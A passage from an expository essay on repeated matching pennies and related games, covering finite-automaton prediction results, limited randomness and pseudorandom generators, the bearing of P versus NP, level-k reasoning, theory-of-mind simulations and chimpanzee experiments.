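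Neyman and Spencer get below $2^k$ by letting the larger player keep a block that is almost right. Of the $2^{100}$ possible lists of 100 guesses, only one makes no mistakes against a given opponent, but 5,051 make two or fewer. Accepting a few mistakes therefore makes success much more likely, so fewer blocks are enough. The larger player then repeats those mistakes forever, but this does little harm if they are rare.

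For much smaller exponential advantages, such as $1.5^k$ states, the result depends on whether the smaller player can react to its opponent. If it can only repeat a fixed cycle, Peretz's formula gives the larger player an error rate of about 8 percent in the limit. If it can react, the exact value is an open problem in Neyman's *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata* (2006). Neyman conjectures that the value changes smoothly as the ratio $(\log m)/k$ rises, except perhaps for one jump.

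### A single automaton that beats every smaller one

In the block construction, the larger player chooses an automaton at random and has a small chance of failing. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, proved that the random choice isn't necessary. Odds and evens is another name for matching pennies. For every $k$, a single automaton whose number of states is $2^k$ times a polynomial in $k$ wins all but a finite number of rounds against every automaton with $k$ states, so the smaller player would lose even after studying it before the match.

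Ben-Porath had already described a single, much larger automaton that does this. It goes through a list of every possible $k$-state opponent, playing perfectly against each one until a loss rules that opponent out, then moving to the next. There are about $10^{24}$ possible ten-state opponents, and the automaton needs about $10^{25}$ states to handle them.

Makarov realised that most of the information in that list is useless. A player who means to win every round needs to know only the path the opponent follows while it keeps losing, not what it would do after winning a round. This path must start to loop within $k$ rounds. There are at most $k\,2^{k+1}$ different paths with exactly $k$ states, which is 20,480 for $k = 10$.

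Because the player throws away the rest of the information, it can no longer work out which state the opponent is in after a wrong guess. Makarov therefore puts many copies of every path in a random order around a ring, and his automaton moves on to the next path after each loss. For $k = 10$, with about 2,200 copies of each path, there is some chance that a random ring beats every possible opponent, so at least one ring must do so. That ring has fewer than a billion states, but the proof doesn't identify it.

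Makarov also proved that no automaton can do this with many fewer than $2^k$ states. Some opponents repeat a pattern of $k$ moves for as long as they lose. To beat one of them forever, the larger automaton must settle into a loop that shows the same pattern. Different patterns need separate loops, because each state leads to only one next state after a win. There are about $2^k/k$ different patterns, if we count those that differ only in their starting point as one and leave out those that repeat a shorter pattern. Each needs at least $k$ states. For $k = 10$ there are 99 such patterns, so the winner needs at least 990 states, close to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

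This lower bound is consistent with near-perfect prediction using $1.999^k$ states, because Neyman and Spencer allow a small share of losses to continue forever, whereas Makarov's automaton must eventually stop losing altogether.

A player who knows how the opponent works can win with far less memory. Makarov gives a simple proof that if the larger player knows everything about the opponent's automaton except its starting state, $k^2$ states are enough to win all but finitely many rounds. For $k = 100$, that is 10,000 states instead of roughly $10^{30}$.

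### How many rounds it takes to learn an opponent

All these results assume endless matches, but in a real match the larger player may run out of rounds before learning enough. Neyman and Okada (2000), in *Two-person repeated games with finite automata*, studied a player with limited memory against one with no limit. According to Neyman and Spencer, the paper shows that the unlimited player can predict nearly all of a $k$-state opponent's moves if the match lasts many times longer than $k \log k$ rounds.

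The majority method from the previous section shows where this number comes from. If the unlimited player starts with a list of all the $k$-state automata, each lost round eliminates at least half of those left. The full list has $k^{2k+1}\,2^k$ entries, so the number of lost rounds is at most

$$\log_2\!\left(k^{2k+1}\,2^k\right) = (2k+1)\log_2 k + k$$

For $k = 100$, this is about 1,435. In a match of 100,000 rounds, the unlimited player would win more than 98 percent.

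In the first $k$ rounds, however, even unlimited memory doesn't help the larger player, because the smaller player can store $k$ coin tosses and show each one once. Neyman conjectured in 1997 that the smaller player stays safe in any match much shorter than $k \log k$ rounds. This is plausible because an automaton's moves and its rules for changing state can both be random, which gives it room for more than $k$ random bits. Neyman and Spencer still described it as a conjecture in 2008.

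The unlimited player's speed depends on having far more than $2^k$ states. According to Neyman and Spencer, the result for unlimited players also holds for a player with more than $2^T$ states in a match of $T$ rounds. That is enough to give every possible sequence of the opponent's moves its own state. A player who relies on random blocks learns much more slowly. Against a 100-state opponent, this player would play more than $10^{30}$ blocks on average before finding one with 100 correct guesses. At a billion rounds a second, that would take at least 40 trillion years.

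Learning is much faster if the opponent can only repeat a fixed cycle. Peretz's automata settle into their final pattern of play after little more than $4k$ rounds, but they keep making some errors unless they have about $2^k$ states.

### Are states a fair measure of intelligence?

A player who remembers every move in a match of 100,000 rounds has $2^{100{,}000}$ states by this count, but needs only 100,000 bits of memory, or 12.5 kilobytes. O'Connell and Stearns (2003), in *On Finite Strategy Sets for Finitely Repeated Zero-Sum Games*, argue that the number of states is a very poor measure of complexity. They compare three strategies for matching pennies, using the number $2^{20}$, which is about a million:

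| Strategy | Memory needed, not counting the program | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show heads once every $2^{20}$ rounds, otherwise tails | 20 bits | $2^{20}$ |
| Repeat a random list of $2^{20}$ moves | About a million bits | $2^{20}$ |
| Copy the opponent's move from $2^{20}$ rounds ago | About a million bits | About $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ |

The random list takes about 50,000 times as much memory as the simple counting rule, yet both have the same number of states. A strategy that copies the opponent takes no more memory than the random list, but it has exponentially more states because what it stores changes during the match, while the list stays fixed.

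Ben-Porath's result looks very different if we measure players by bits of memory instead of states. The smaller player in his proof stores $k$ random bits, and a program may need only $k$ bits to keep track of which of $2^k$ states it is in, so an exponential advantage in states can be no advantage in memory. O'Connell and Stearns cite a 1989 result by Stearns that a player with some fixed multiple of $n$ bits can defeat any opponent limited to $n$ bits. Ben-Porath extended his theorem to other measures of complexity, but only those that stay fairly close to the number of states, which the number of bits does not.

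Counting only the bits that change during play can also be misleading. With $k = 100$, a program could record its place in the random-block automaton in 116 bits. But it would also need the list of about $6 \times 10^{34}$ guesses, far more than any computer could store. Stearns's strategies instead rely on very long computations before each move, and O'Connell and Stearns call them "extremely impractical".

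Another possible measure is how many recent rounds a player can remember. Neyman's survey includes a 1988 theorem by Ehud Lehrer, closely resembling Ben-Porath's. If one player remembers the last $n$ rounds, the other gains nothing in the limit unless they remember a number of rounds exponential in $n$. Lehrer's players can use any rule, however complicated, to turn the recent past into a move, so the theorem doesn't contradict Stearns, even though remembering a round takes only a couple of bits.

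A player who remembers the last 100 rounds can follow a random list of a billion coin tosses, because the last 100 tosses almost certainly occur at only one place in the list and so determine the next one. An opponent who remembers the last 10,000 rounds can predict barely more than half the moves. The first player's advantage comes from the list, which is not counted when memory is measured in rounds.

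Each measure therefore favours players who rely on resources it doesn't count. Neyman and Okada mention Kolmogorov complexity as another option, but it counts a short program that checks every possible opponent as simple, even if the program needs an impossible amount of memory and time. The number of states is a reasonable measure for a machine that has to answer at once from a stored table. But when a player can compute between moves, the exponential threshold overstates how safe the smaller player is.

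A player's memory may also grow during a match. *Growing Strategy Sets in Repeated Games* considers a player whose number of available strategies increases from round to round, facing an opponent with no limits. If the number grows more slowly than exponentially, the opponent has a single deterministic strategy that in the long run does as well as seeing every move in advance. The theorem holds whether strategies are stored as automata or in any other way. It doesn't cover a player who tosses a new coin every round, because the number of possible sequences of tosses doubles each time.

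## Randomness as a defence against a stronger predictor

A player who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin before each round of matching pennies holds every opponent to an expected score of 0, even one who knows the player's whole program and every earlier toss. A smarter opponent, meaning here one with more computation, does no better.

The defence uses one toss per round, though. A player with fewer tosses than rounds must choose the other moves in another way, such as by habit, a fixed pattern or a program, and a stronger predictor may be able to exploit those moves.

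### Making up random moves

Hubáček and colleagues note that people are bad at inventing random moves without a coin. Hagelbarger's machine exploited this with only eight small counters. By his tally, it won 5,218 rounds against people and lost 4,577, an average gain of about 0.065 points a round. If the people had tossed coins, the chance of the machine doing this well would have been less than one in ten billion.

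People who imitate a coin tend to switch sides too often, because long runs don't look random to them. In 100 real tosses, there is about an 81 percent chance of a run of at least six heads or six tails. A mismatcher who switches 60 percent of the time still shows each side equally often, but loses an average of 0.2 points a round to a matcher who always bets on a switch.

Halprin and Naor proposed using people's moves in a competitive game as input for generating random numbers. Work by Hubáček and colleagues supports Halprin and Naor's choice of a zero-sum game, because playing one well requires fresh randomness in every round.

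### When the coins run short

Budinich and Fortnow (2018), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, calculated the cost of having too few coins. The opponent in their model knows the player's program but not how the coins landed. Suppose a mismatcher tosses two coins before a four-round match and uses this program:

| Coins | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
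| Heads, heads | Heads | Heads | Tails | Heads |
| Heads, tails | Heads | Tails | Tails | Tails |
| Tails, heads | Tails | Heads | Heads | Tails |
| Tails, tails | Tails | Tails | Heads | Heads |

The matcher can only guess in the first round, since two rows start with heads and two with tails. The second round is also a guess. After that, only one row still fits, so the matcher is certain to win the last two rounds. The matcher's expected score is 2 points over four rounds, or 0.5 per round.

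In general, if a player has fewer than $n(1-\gamma)$ coin tosses for a match of $n$ rounds, an opponent with unlimited computation can average at least $\gamma$ points a round. The opponent does this by applying the majority method described earlier to a list of every possible result of the tosses. With 600 tosses for 1,000 rounds, for example, the player loses an average of at least about 0.4 points a round to such an opponent.

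The proof keeps a running tally of the opponent's points minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of results left on the list. At the start this is at least $-n(1-\gamma)$. If a share $p$ of the remaining results lead to the more common move, the tally rises in that round by an average of

$$(2p-1) + \left[-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

The first part is the expected number of points, and the part in square brackets is the expected information about the coins, in bits. If the results are evenly split, the opponent expects no points but learns one bit, and if they all agree, it is certain to win a point but learns nothing. At $p = 0.8$, it expects 0.6 points and 0.72 bits. The sum is never less than 1, so the tally's expected value after $n$ rounds is at least $n\gamma$. At least one result must still be on the list, so the opponent's points are at least as high as the tally.

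If both players are short of coins, no pair of strategies is stable. When each has fewer than 100 coins for 1,000 rounds, at least one can always gain more than 0.9 a round by switching to the majority method. Budinich and Fortnow also show that this bound is exact. If each player has exactly 100 coins, both can toss them in the first 100 rounds, after which the matcher always shows heads and the mismatcher alternates. Neither player can gain more than 0.9 a round by switching from these strategies.

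Players don't always need an unlimited number of coin flips for an endless match. If each round counts for 99 percent as much as the one before, 917 flips per player are enough to keep the total gain from switching below 0.01 points, because the rounds after that hardly matter.

### How much randomness other games need

Other games need different amounts of randomness. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, which for a strategy that plays its moves with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ is

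$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy. The minimax strategy has 0.97 bits in the uneven version of matching pennies, where it plays one row two-fifths of the time, and 1.58 bits in rock-paper-scissors.

Hubáček and colleagues proved that repeating any two-player zero-sum game doesn't reduce the randomness a player needs per round. If a minimax strategy needs at least $\beta$ bits in one round, an equilibrium of the $n$-round match needs at least $n\beta$. A player who falls short by a fixed percentage loses a fixed amount per round to an opponent with unlimited computation. For example, if a fifth of the randomness is missing, then however the player spreads out the rest, at least one round in nine gets no more than 90 percent of the required bits, and the opponent can gain an advantage in those rounds.

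Neyman and Okada (2000), in *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*, found exactly how much a player with limited randomness can guarantee in a long match. In matching pennies played for one point a round, a fully unpredictable player needs one random bit per round, and a player with less can limit the average loss per round to the missing fraction of a bit. To do this, the player has to concentrate the randomness in some rounds instead of using a little in every round. With half a bit per round, tossing a fair coin in half the rounds and playing a fixed move in the others limits the average loss to 0.5 points a round. The same randomness is enough to toss a biased coin in every round that lands heads 11 percent of the time, but an opponent who always bets on tails would then win an average of 0.78 points a round.

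The table applies their formula to both versions of the game. For the uneven version, it gives the row player's score.

| Share of the needed randomness | Matching pennies | Uneven version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 90% | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| None | −1 | −1 |

Entropy also explains why a player with $k$ states is safe for only about $k \log k$ rounds against an unlimited opponent. A random choice among all $k$-state automata has at most a fixed multiple of $k \log k$ bits of entropy, so a much longer match has almost no randomness per round.

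Games that aren't zero-sum can need far less randomness. In one example from Hubáček and colleagues, two players earn 3 points each per round by cooperating, and each can punish the other for breaking the arrangement. However long the match is, they can cooperate until the last round and then toss one coin each. In another of their games, a player who makes the same move every time can't be exploited, because that move gives the opponent the same payoff whatever the opponent does.

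### Stretching a short seed

To use the majority method against a player with 500 coins, an opponent has to consider $2^{500}$, or about $3 \times 10^{150}$, possible results. Budinich and Fortnow point out that finding the majority is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle such as 3-SAT. An opponent limited to polynomial time probably can't do this, so a player with few coins has another defence:

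1. Before the match, toss a few coins and keep the results secret. They are the seed.
2. Feed the seed into a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a few random bits into many that no polynomial-time observer can tell from coin tosses.
3. Play the resulting bits in order, showing heads for 1 and tails for 0.

An unlimited opponent would still win nearly every round, because the moves contain no more randomness than the seed. But an opponent limited to polynomial time gains almost nothing. If one did gain a noticeable amount, anyone could test a list of bits by running a mock match between that opponent and a player who uses the bits as moves. The opponent would win any particular round half the time if the bits came from a coin, but would win at least one round noticeably more often if they came from the generator. The mock match would therefore be a fast way to tell the generator's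 output from coin tosses, and by definition no such way exists.

Cryptographers build these generators from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product.

Budinich and Fortnow describe one such generator. It uses a one-way function $f$ that turns each string of bits into a different string of the same length. The seed consists of two secret strings, $x$ and $y$. The player applies $f$ to $x repeatedly to get $n$ strings, then uses them in reverse order. For each move, the player counts the positions where the next string and $y$ both have a 1. An odd count means heads and an even count means tails. For example, 1011 and 1101 both have a 1 in two positions, so the move is tails.

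Using the strings in reverse order protects the player, because even an opponent who saw every string used so far would have to invert $f$ to get the next one.

Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved in 1999 that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. If they exist, the number of coin flips needed can grow as slowly as any fixed positive power of the number of rounds. A million rounds would take 1,000 flips if the number grew as the square root, and 100 if it grew as the cube root. These figures only illustrate the rate of growth, because the theorem applies to sufficiently long matches and gives no minimum length.

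The player with more computation won in Hibbard's contest, but a player with less computation can nearly eliminate that advantage by using a pseudorandom generator to choose its moves. The generator might take $n^3$ steps to produce the moves, yet an opponent with $n^{10}$ steps gains almost nothing once the match is long enough.

A player with plenty of computation needs even fewer coins. Under a further assumption about hard problems, Budinich and Fortnow show that a fixed multiple of $\log n$ coins is enough against an opponent who can take at most $n^k$ steps, for some fixed $k$. The pseudorandom generator needs more computation than the opponent has, so the player with few coins must be the smarter one here.

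### What happens without one-way functions

If one-way functions don't exist, a short seed isn't safe. A program that turns seeds into moves is easy to run forwards. Without one-way functions, it is also easy to run backwards on typical inputs, from a record of the moves to a seed that would have produced them. Hubáček and colleagues use this idea, together with a learning algorithm by Naor and Rothblum, to exploit a player with a short seed:

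1. Play the minimax strategy and record both players' moves.
2. After each round, run the learning algorithm on the record. At first, many seeds fit and they disagree about the next move, so keep playing the minimax strategy.
3. When the algorithm settles on a guess at the seed, use it to predict the next move and play the best response.
4. Go back to the minimax strategy for the rest of the match.

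The number of rounds the algorithm needs is proportional to the number of coins in the seed, so it finishes in time if the match is long enough. The guessed seed doesn't have to be the true one, as long as it almost always predicts that round correctly.

The guaranteed gain is tiny. Over $n$ rounds, the player expects at least the value of the game in every round and a fixed amount $c$ more in just one, an average gain of $c/n$ a round. In matching pennies, $c$ can't exceed 1, so the proof guarantees at most one extra point in a match of a million rounds. A player with unlimited computation would win almost a million. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether an efficient player can always gain a fixed amount per round from an opponent with a short seed.

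### How well the defence holds up

Computational hardness can therefore protect a weaker player, but only against an opponent with limited computation, because one with enough can break any generator by trying every seed. A seed made from 40 coin flips has about a trillion possible values, and trying them all takes 18 minutes at a billion a second. With 128 flips, the search would take about 10 trillion years even at $10^{18}$ a second. Each extra flip doubles the opponent's search and adds very little work for the player.

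The defence can fail completely. An opponent able to search every seed made from 128 coin tosses would lose at most 128 rounds, even in a match of a million. A player who tosses a fresh coin every round avoids this risk. The results of a million tosses take up only 125 kilobytes, and if the player makes each toss just before using it, there is no seed for the opponent to steal.

A coin or random number generator helps only a player who knows which moves to choose between and how often to play each. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, everyone can work this out. In no-limit hold'em, players have only approximate answers. In chess, a weaker player could toss a coin to choose between two moves, but if both moves lose, the stronger player can still win.

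### Would a proof that P equals NP break the defence?

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Quanta Magazine reports that no function cryptographers currently use has been proved to be one-way, and that secure cryptography would be impossible without such functions.

If P equals NP, no pseudorandom generator is safe against a polynomial-time opponent, though fresh coin tosses still are. Anyone can check a proposed seed quickly by running the generator and comparing its output with the moves so far, so finding a seed that fits is an NP problem. The opponent could therefore find one in polynomial time. A theorem that Larry Stockmeyer published in 1983 implies that the opponent could also estimate what share of the remaining seeds lead to heads. The majority method requires little more than this estimate, so the opponent could win almost as much as one with unlimited computation.

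Basu and Sabin (2026) warn in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that if AI solves P versus NP, everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets is at risk. This is true only if P equals NP and the method for solving NP problems is fast in practice. A method that takes $n^{100}$ steps is polynomial but too slow to use. A proof that P does not equal NP wouldn't prove that generators are safe, because it would establish only worst-case hardness, and a generator needs a problem that is hard for typical seeds.

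The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis leaves the existence of one-way functions open. The new algorithms count the solutions of a 3-SAT puzzle, as the majority method requires, but they take far more than polynomial time. Fortnow writes on Computational Complexity that they give nothing new for NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating these into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a generator also adds variables, for the steps of its calculation, so a 128-bit seed could become a puzzle with thousands of variables, and trying all the seeds directly would be faster.

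Still, widely held beliefs about hardness can be wrong. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post by Bill Gasarch on Computational Complexity, describes two other conjectures that fell the same month. One concerned the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Most researchers believed that the time needed for a list of $n$ numbers couldn't grow more slowly than about $n^2$, but Anthropic found a method that takes $n^{1.9992}$ steps. For a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1 percent, ignoring constant factors.

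A particular generator can also fail even if one-way functions exist, because its function may turn out to be easy to reverse. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the US National Security Agency urged government agencies and businesses to upgrade their encryption immediately. AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. Government cybersecurity agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances don't pose an immediate and widespread threat to cryptography.

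## Reasoning about the opponent's reasoning

If a player chooses each move by tossing a fair coin, the opponent can't predict it better than chance. But most people choose their moves for a reason, and an opponent who can guess the reason can often predict the move. This takes far less work than simulating every possible program. In this section, a smarter player is one who can follow such reasoning through more steps, or who has a better idea of what the opponent wants.

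### One step ahead or two

Economists sort the steps of reasoning into levels. A level-0 player chooses by habit or at random, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. For example, suppose that a level-0 player of rock-paper-scissors always throws rock:

| Level | Expects the opponent to throw | Throws |
| --- | --- | --- |
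| 0 | Nothing in particular | Rock |
| 1 | Rock | Paper |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock |

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who reasons one level above the opponent wins, but a player two levels above loses. A level-2 player throws scissors, which beats a level-1 player's paper but loses to the rock of a level-0 player, who isn't thinking at all. A player three levels above throws the same shape as the opponent and ties.

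A player who can reason to level 2 can also play at level 1, so the ability itself does no harm. The harm comes from overestimating the opponent. Georganas, Healy and Weber note that a player's level, strictly speaking, measures how sophisticated she believes her opponents are.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In a well-known guessing game, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins. If people guess at random, the average is about 50, so a level-1 player guesses 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33 and so guesses 22. In general, a level-$k$ player guesses

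$$50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

which shrinks towards 0. If everyone guesses 0, nobody can do better by changing their guess, and 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose that the group's average turns out to be 35, which makes the target 23.3:

| Steps of reasoning | Guess | Distance from the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 26.7 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 1.1 |
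| 3 | 14.8 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 13.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 23.3 |

In a game where each player tries to guess a set fraction, such as two-thirds, of the group's average guess, a player who reasons all the way to equilibrium does worse than one who takes a single step. The winner is about one step ahead of the rest of the group, and each step beyond that makes the guess worse.

Real groups contain players at different levels. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer and colleagues published in 2004, each player assumes everyone else reasons less deeply. A player who thinks 40 percent of the group are at level 0, 40 percent at level 1 and 20 percent at level 2 expects an average of about 38 and should guess about 25. According to *Cognitive hierarchies in adaptive play*, models like this fit the first rounds of experiments such as Rosemarie Nagel's in 1995 fairly well.

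In later rounds, players seem to start from the previous average instead of 50. If everyone guesses two-thirds of the previous average each time, an average of 35 falls to 23, then 16, then 10, and after ten rounds it is below 1. A guess of 0 is then nearly right, but only because the other players' guesses have also fallen close to 0.

When the game has only two players, the lower guess is always closer to two-thirds of the average. A guess of 0 therefore can't lose, and a player who sees this doesn't need to know anything about the opponent.

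People differ widely in how many steps of reasoning they take, and age explains only part of the difference. Marginal Revolution's *Are You More Strategic than a Fifth Grader?* (2021) describes a study in which some very young players always chose the equilibrium move in a simple game, while some young adults couldn't manage two steps.

### How much each extra step gains

In repeated play, a player can learn how deeply the opponent reasons. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) simulated this in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* using programs that differ in their order of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want.

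A zero-order program predicts that the opponent will keep doing what she has mostly done before. A first-order program also works out what she would do given what she expects from it. Suppose it estimates that she expects it to throw paper half the time, rock 40 percent of the time and scissors 10 percent. Her best response would be paper, which earns her an average of 0.3 points, so the program predicts paper and throws scissors. A second-order program also allows for the possibility that the opponent is reasoning about it in this way, and so on up to fourth order.

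The programs have no access to their opponent's order. Each one keeps a confidence score for every order it can use. The score rises when that order correctly predicts a move that no lower order predicted, and falls when the prediction is wrong. A program can therefore drop back to simpler reasoning against a simple opponent. Its learning speed, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight it gives to recent moves.

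De Weerd and colleagues used four zero-sum games, each with a value of 0. One was rock-paper-scissors. Two others had five moves each. In the first, every move loses to one other move, and in the second, every move loses to two. The fourth was Limited Bidding, in which each player has five tokens numbered 1 to 5 and plays one per round, and the higher token wins the round. Players can use each token only once, so they have to plan ahead.

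The table gives the results for two of the games. Scores run from −1 to 1.

| Match | Rock-paper-scissors | Limited Bidding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First order against zero order | Clear advantage if learning speed is above 0.1 | Clear advantage if learning speed is above 0.08 |
| Second order against first | Clear advantage, slightly smaller | Clear advantage if learning speed is above 0.12, with scores 0.13 lower on average |
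| Third order against second | Small advantage | Average above 0.1 only if the opponent never learns |
| Fourth order against third | The faster learner usually wins | Usually a tie |

The first two steps therefore help a lot, the third helps a little and the fourth hardly at all. The third step also gained little in the five-move game where each move has a single counter, so its small gain in rock-paper-scissors doesn't seem to be just because three moves allow only three different predictions.

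De Weerd and colleagues suggest another cause. Both programs start with simple reasoning and move to higher orders as their predictions succeed. When the third-order program starts reasoning at a higher order than its opponent, all of the second-order program's predictions start to fail, so its confidence in them drops and it returns to zero-order play. The third-order program then lowers its own order to exploit this, which makes it predictable again. The weaker program is hard to model because it keeps changing its strategy.

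Theory of mind also helps less when the opponent has several equally good moves. In the game where every move has two counters, a program that correctly infers what the opponent expects may still fail to predict which counter she will choose. A second-order program that learned slowly lost to a first-order one in this game.

All these programs pick whatever move looks best, so a good enough model can predict them. In simple games, the programs seemed to gain more from remembering past moves than from theory of mind, although in Limited Bidding theory of mind had benefits that memory didn't provide. De Weerd and colleagues later simulated trading, where the players' interests aren't fully opposed, and reported the same diminishing returns above second order in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014).

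Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a programming competition in 2000, in which programs played repeated rock-paper-scissors against one another. A program that played at random finished with only an average score. The champion looked for patterns in its opponents' moves but also allowed for the possibility that they were looking for patterns in its own.

### Do the less smart die out?

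If deeper reasoners won more often, one might expect them to take over a population. Stahl tested this idea with a mathematical model in *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (1991; journal version 1993). In the model, each "dumb" player always uses the same strategy. Players at the first level of smartness know how common each kind of dumb player is, and those at each higher level can also predict everyone at the levels below. The players meet at random to play one fixed game, and types that earn more than average become more common.

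Stahl found that less smart players often survive. The simplest case is a game with only one strategy that stands up to repeated reasoning, such as a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always pays more than cooperating. Smart players work this out and defect. Dumb players who always cooperate die out, but those who always defect earn as much as the smart players, so their numbers grow at the same rate.

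No level of smartness dies out or takes over in games with several reasonable strategies either, provided that the overall pattern of play settles down. If it never settles, dumb players may become rare for a while, but they never die out as long as there is a highest level of smartness. Stahl left open whether smart players could die out in this case.

These results assume that reasoning at a higher level doesn't itself reduce a player's payoff. If maintaining each higher level reduces it more, all levels above some limit die out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, even a tiny reduction would eliminate every smart player, because the thinking gains them nothing. Mohlin (2009) studied the evolution of similar types and found that, under plausible assumptions, several relatively unsophisticated types survive together.

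One objection is that the players face the same game forever, which gives a fixed habit the best possible chance. Stahl replied that habits could differ from game to game. With ten games and three strategies in each, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible sets of habits, and one of them has the right strategy for every game. But with 100 games there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ sets, more than any real population could include.

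### When it pays to know what others want

New situations favour players who can model others. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, Robalino and Robson (2014) studied players who take turns in a game where the number of possible outcomes keeps growing. Each player knows their own preferences but not those of the others.

In a small version of the game, the first player picks one of two boxes, and the second player picks one of the two outcomes inside it. Suppose the left box contains the first player's favourite and least favourite outcomes, and the right box contains two middling ones. The left box is the better choice only if the second player also prefers the first player's favourite to the other outcome in that box.

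A naive player has to guess each time a new combination of boxes comes up. A sophisticated player remembers which outcomes the second player has chosen over which others, and can apply this knowledge to new combinations.

With 100 possible outcomes, there are 100 million ways to fill the four places in the boxes, but only 4,950 pairs of outcomes to compare. Adding one more outcome creates about 4 million new combinations but only 100 new pairs. If people play 10,000 games before the next outcome appears, a sophisticated player has time to learn most of the new preferences, while a naive player will see only a tiny fraction of the new games.

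The general theorem depends on how fast new outcomes arrive. Suppose the number of games between arrivals grows like $m^\alpha$, where $m$ is the number of outcomes so far and $\alpha$ is a constant. If players have $A$ choices at each turn, sophisticated players who use backward induction eventually take over when

$$1 < \alpha < A^2 - 1$$

For the boxes, $A$ is 2, so $\alpha$ must lie between 1 and 3. The result applies to every player except the last to move, who doesn't need to know anyone else's preferences. It also holds if sophistication slightly lowers a player's payoff in every game. Stahl's lucky habit can't survive here, because new games keep arriving and any fixed habit will be wrong in some share of them.

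If $\alpha$ is below 1, new outcomes arrive too fast for anyone to keep up, and the result depends on how each type plays when it doesn't know what to do. If $\alpha$ is above the upper limit, naive players in at least one role have seen most of their games before. They may then do as well as the sophisticated players, and could do better because they spend less effort on thinking.

Robalino and Robson illustrate the difference with vervet monkeys. When two groups fight, a monkey on the losing side sometimes gives the leopard alarm call, and all the monkeys scatter. The caller may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may once have made the call by accident and then repeated what worked, as a naive player would.

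The theorem assumes large populations whose members meet at random, so nobody gains by disguising their preferences. Two rivals who meet repeatedly have a reason to mislead each other, which would make learning harder. The sophisticated players also need opponents who have stable preferences and act on them.

### Chimpanzees and people

Players may not need much reasoning to come close to equilibrium. *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014) compared chimpanzees with people in games like matching pennies. In each round, two players chose left or right, and the matcher won a reward if their choices were the same, while the mismatcher won if they differed. Nobody told the players what their opponent could win.

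The six chimpanzees, three mothers and their offspring, played for cubes of apple in three versions of the game. Only the matcher's rewards differed between versions, yet in equilibrium the mismatcher is the one who should adjust. For example, suppose the matcher gets four cubes for a match on the left and one for a match on the right. If the mismatcher chooses right 80 percent of the time, the two sides are equally attractive to the matcher, since a 20 percent chance of four cubes is worth the same on average as an 80 percent chance of one.

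| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mismatcher's share of right choices in equilibrium | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| Chimpanzee mismatchers' actual share | 50% | 73% | 79% |

Sixteen Japanese students and twelve men from the village of Bossou in Guinea played only the third game. Their choices were on average about 13 percentage points from equilibrium, compared with 2 points for the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees played many more rounds, but the difference remained when Martin and colleagues compared only the first 400 rounds.

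Martin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may be better than humans at tracking an opponent's choices. Young chimpanzees constantly practise competing, and according to one hypothesis, humans lost some memory skills as their brains made room for language. In the study's statistical model, chimpanzees adjusted more strongly than humans to their opponents' recent moves, but the analysis excluded the quarter of chimpanzee sessions in which a player strongly favoured one side.

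The difference may also come from how the experiments were run. The chimpanzees were closely related and had used touch screens in earlier research, while the villagers placed bottle caps on a table. Martin and colleagues argue that kinship should have made the chimpanzees less competitive and so moved them away from equilibrium. Motivation also seems an unlikely explanation, because the students played for 1-yen rewards and the villagers for winnings worth four loaves of bread on average, yet both groups played similarly. Still, six animals are a small sample, and the human players couldn't talk to each other.

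No chimpanzee played against a person, so the study doesn't establish which species would win. A player who chooses each side with the right frequency can still be exploited if the choices are predictable, like those of the mismatcher who alternates heads and tails. The statistical model predicted the chimpanzees' individual choices better than the humans', so a smarter opponent might have been able to exploit the chimpanzees.

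### Why rational players may never learn to predict each other

Players can approach the equilibrium frequencies without being able to predict each other. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games two perfectly rational players can't both learn to predict each other, whatever method they use to learn from each other's moves.

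In their example, two people play matching pennies for snacks. If both coins show heads, the mismatcher buys the matcher an ice cream, and if both show tails, a milkshake. If the coins differ, the matcher buys the mismatcher a cola or a bag of chips. Neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each snack.

Suppose the matcher values the ice cream at 1.37 and the milkshake at 1, and ignore the cost of losing. Heads and tails are equally good for the matcher only if the mismatcher shows heads with probability exactly $1/2.37$, or about 0.4219. If the matcher forecasts 0.42, tails is slightly better, and a perfectly rational player will choose tails for certain.

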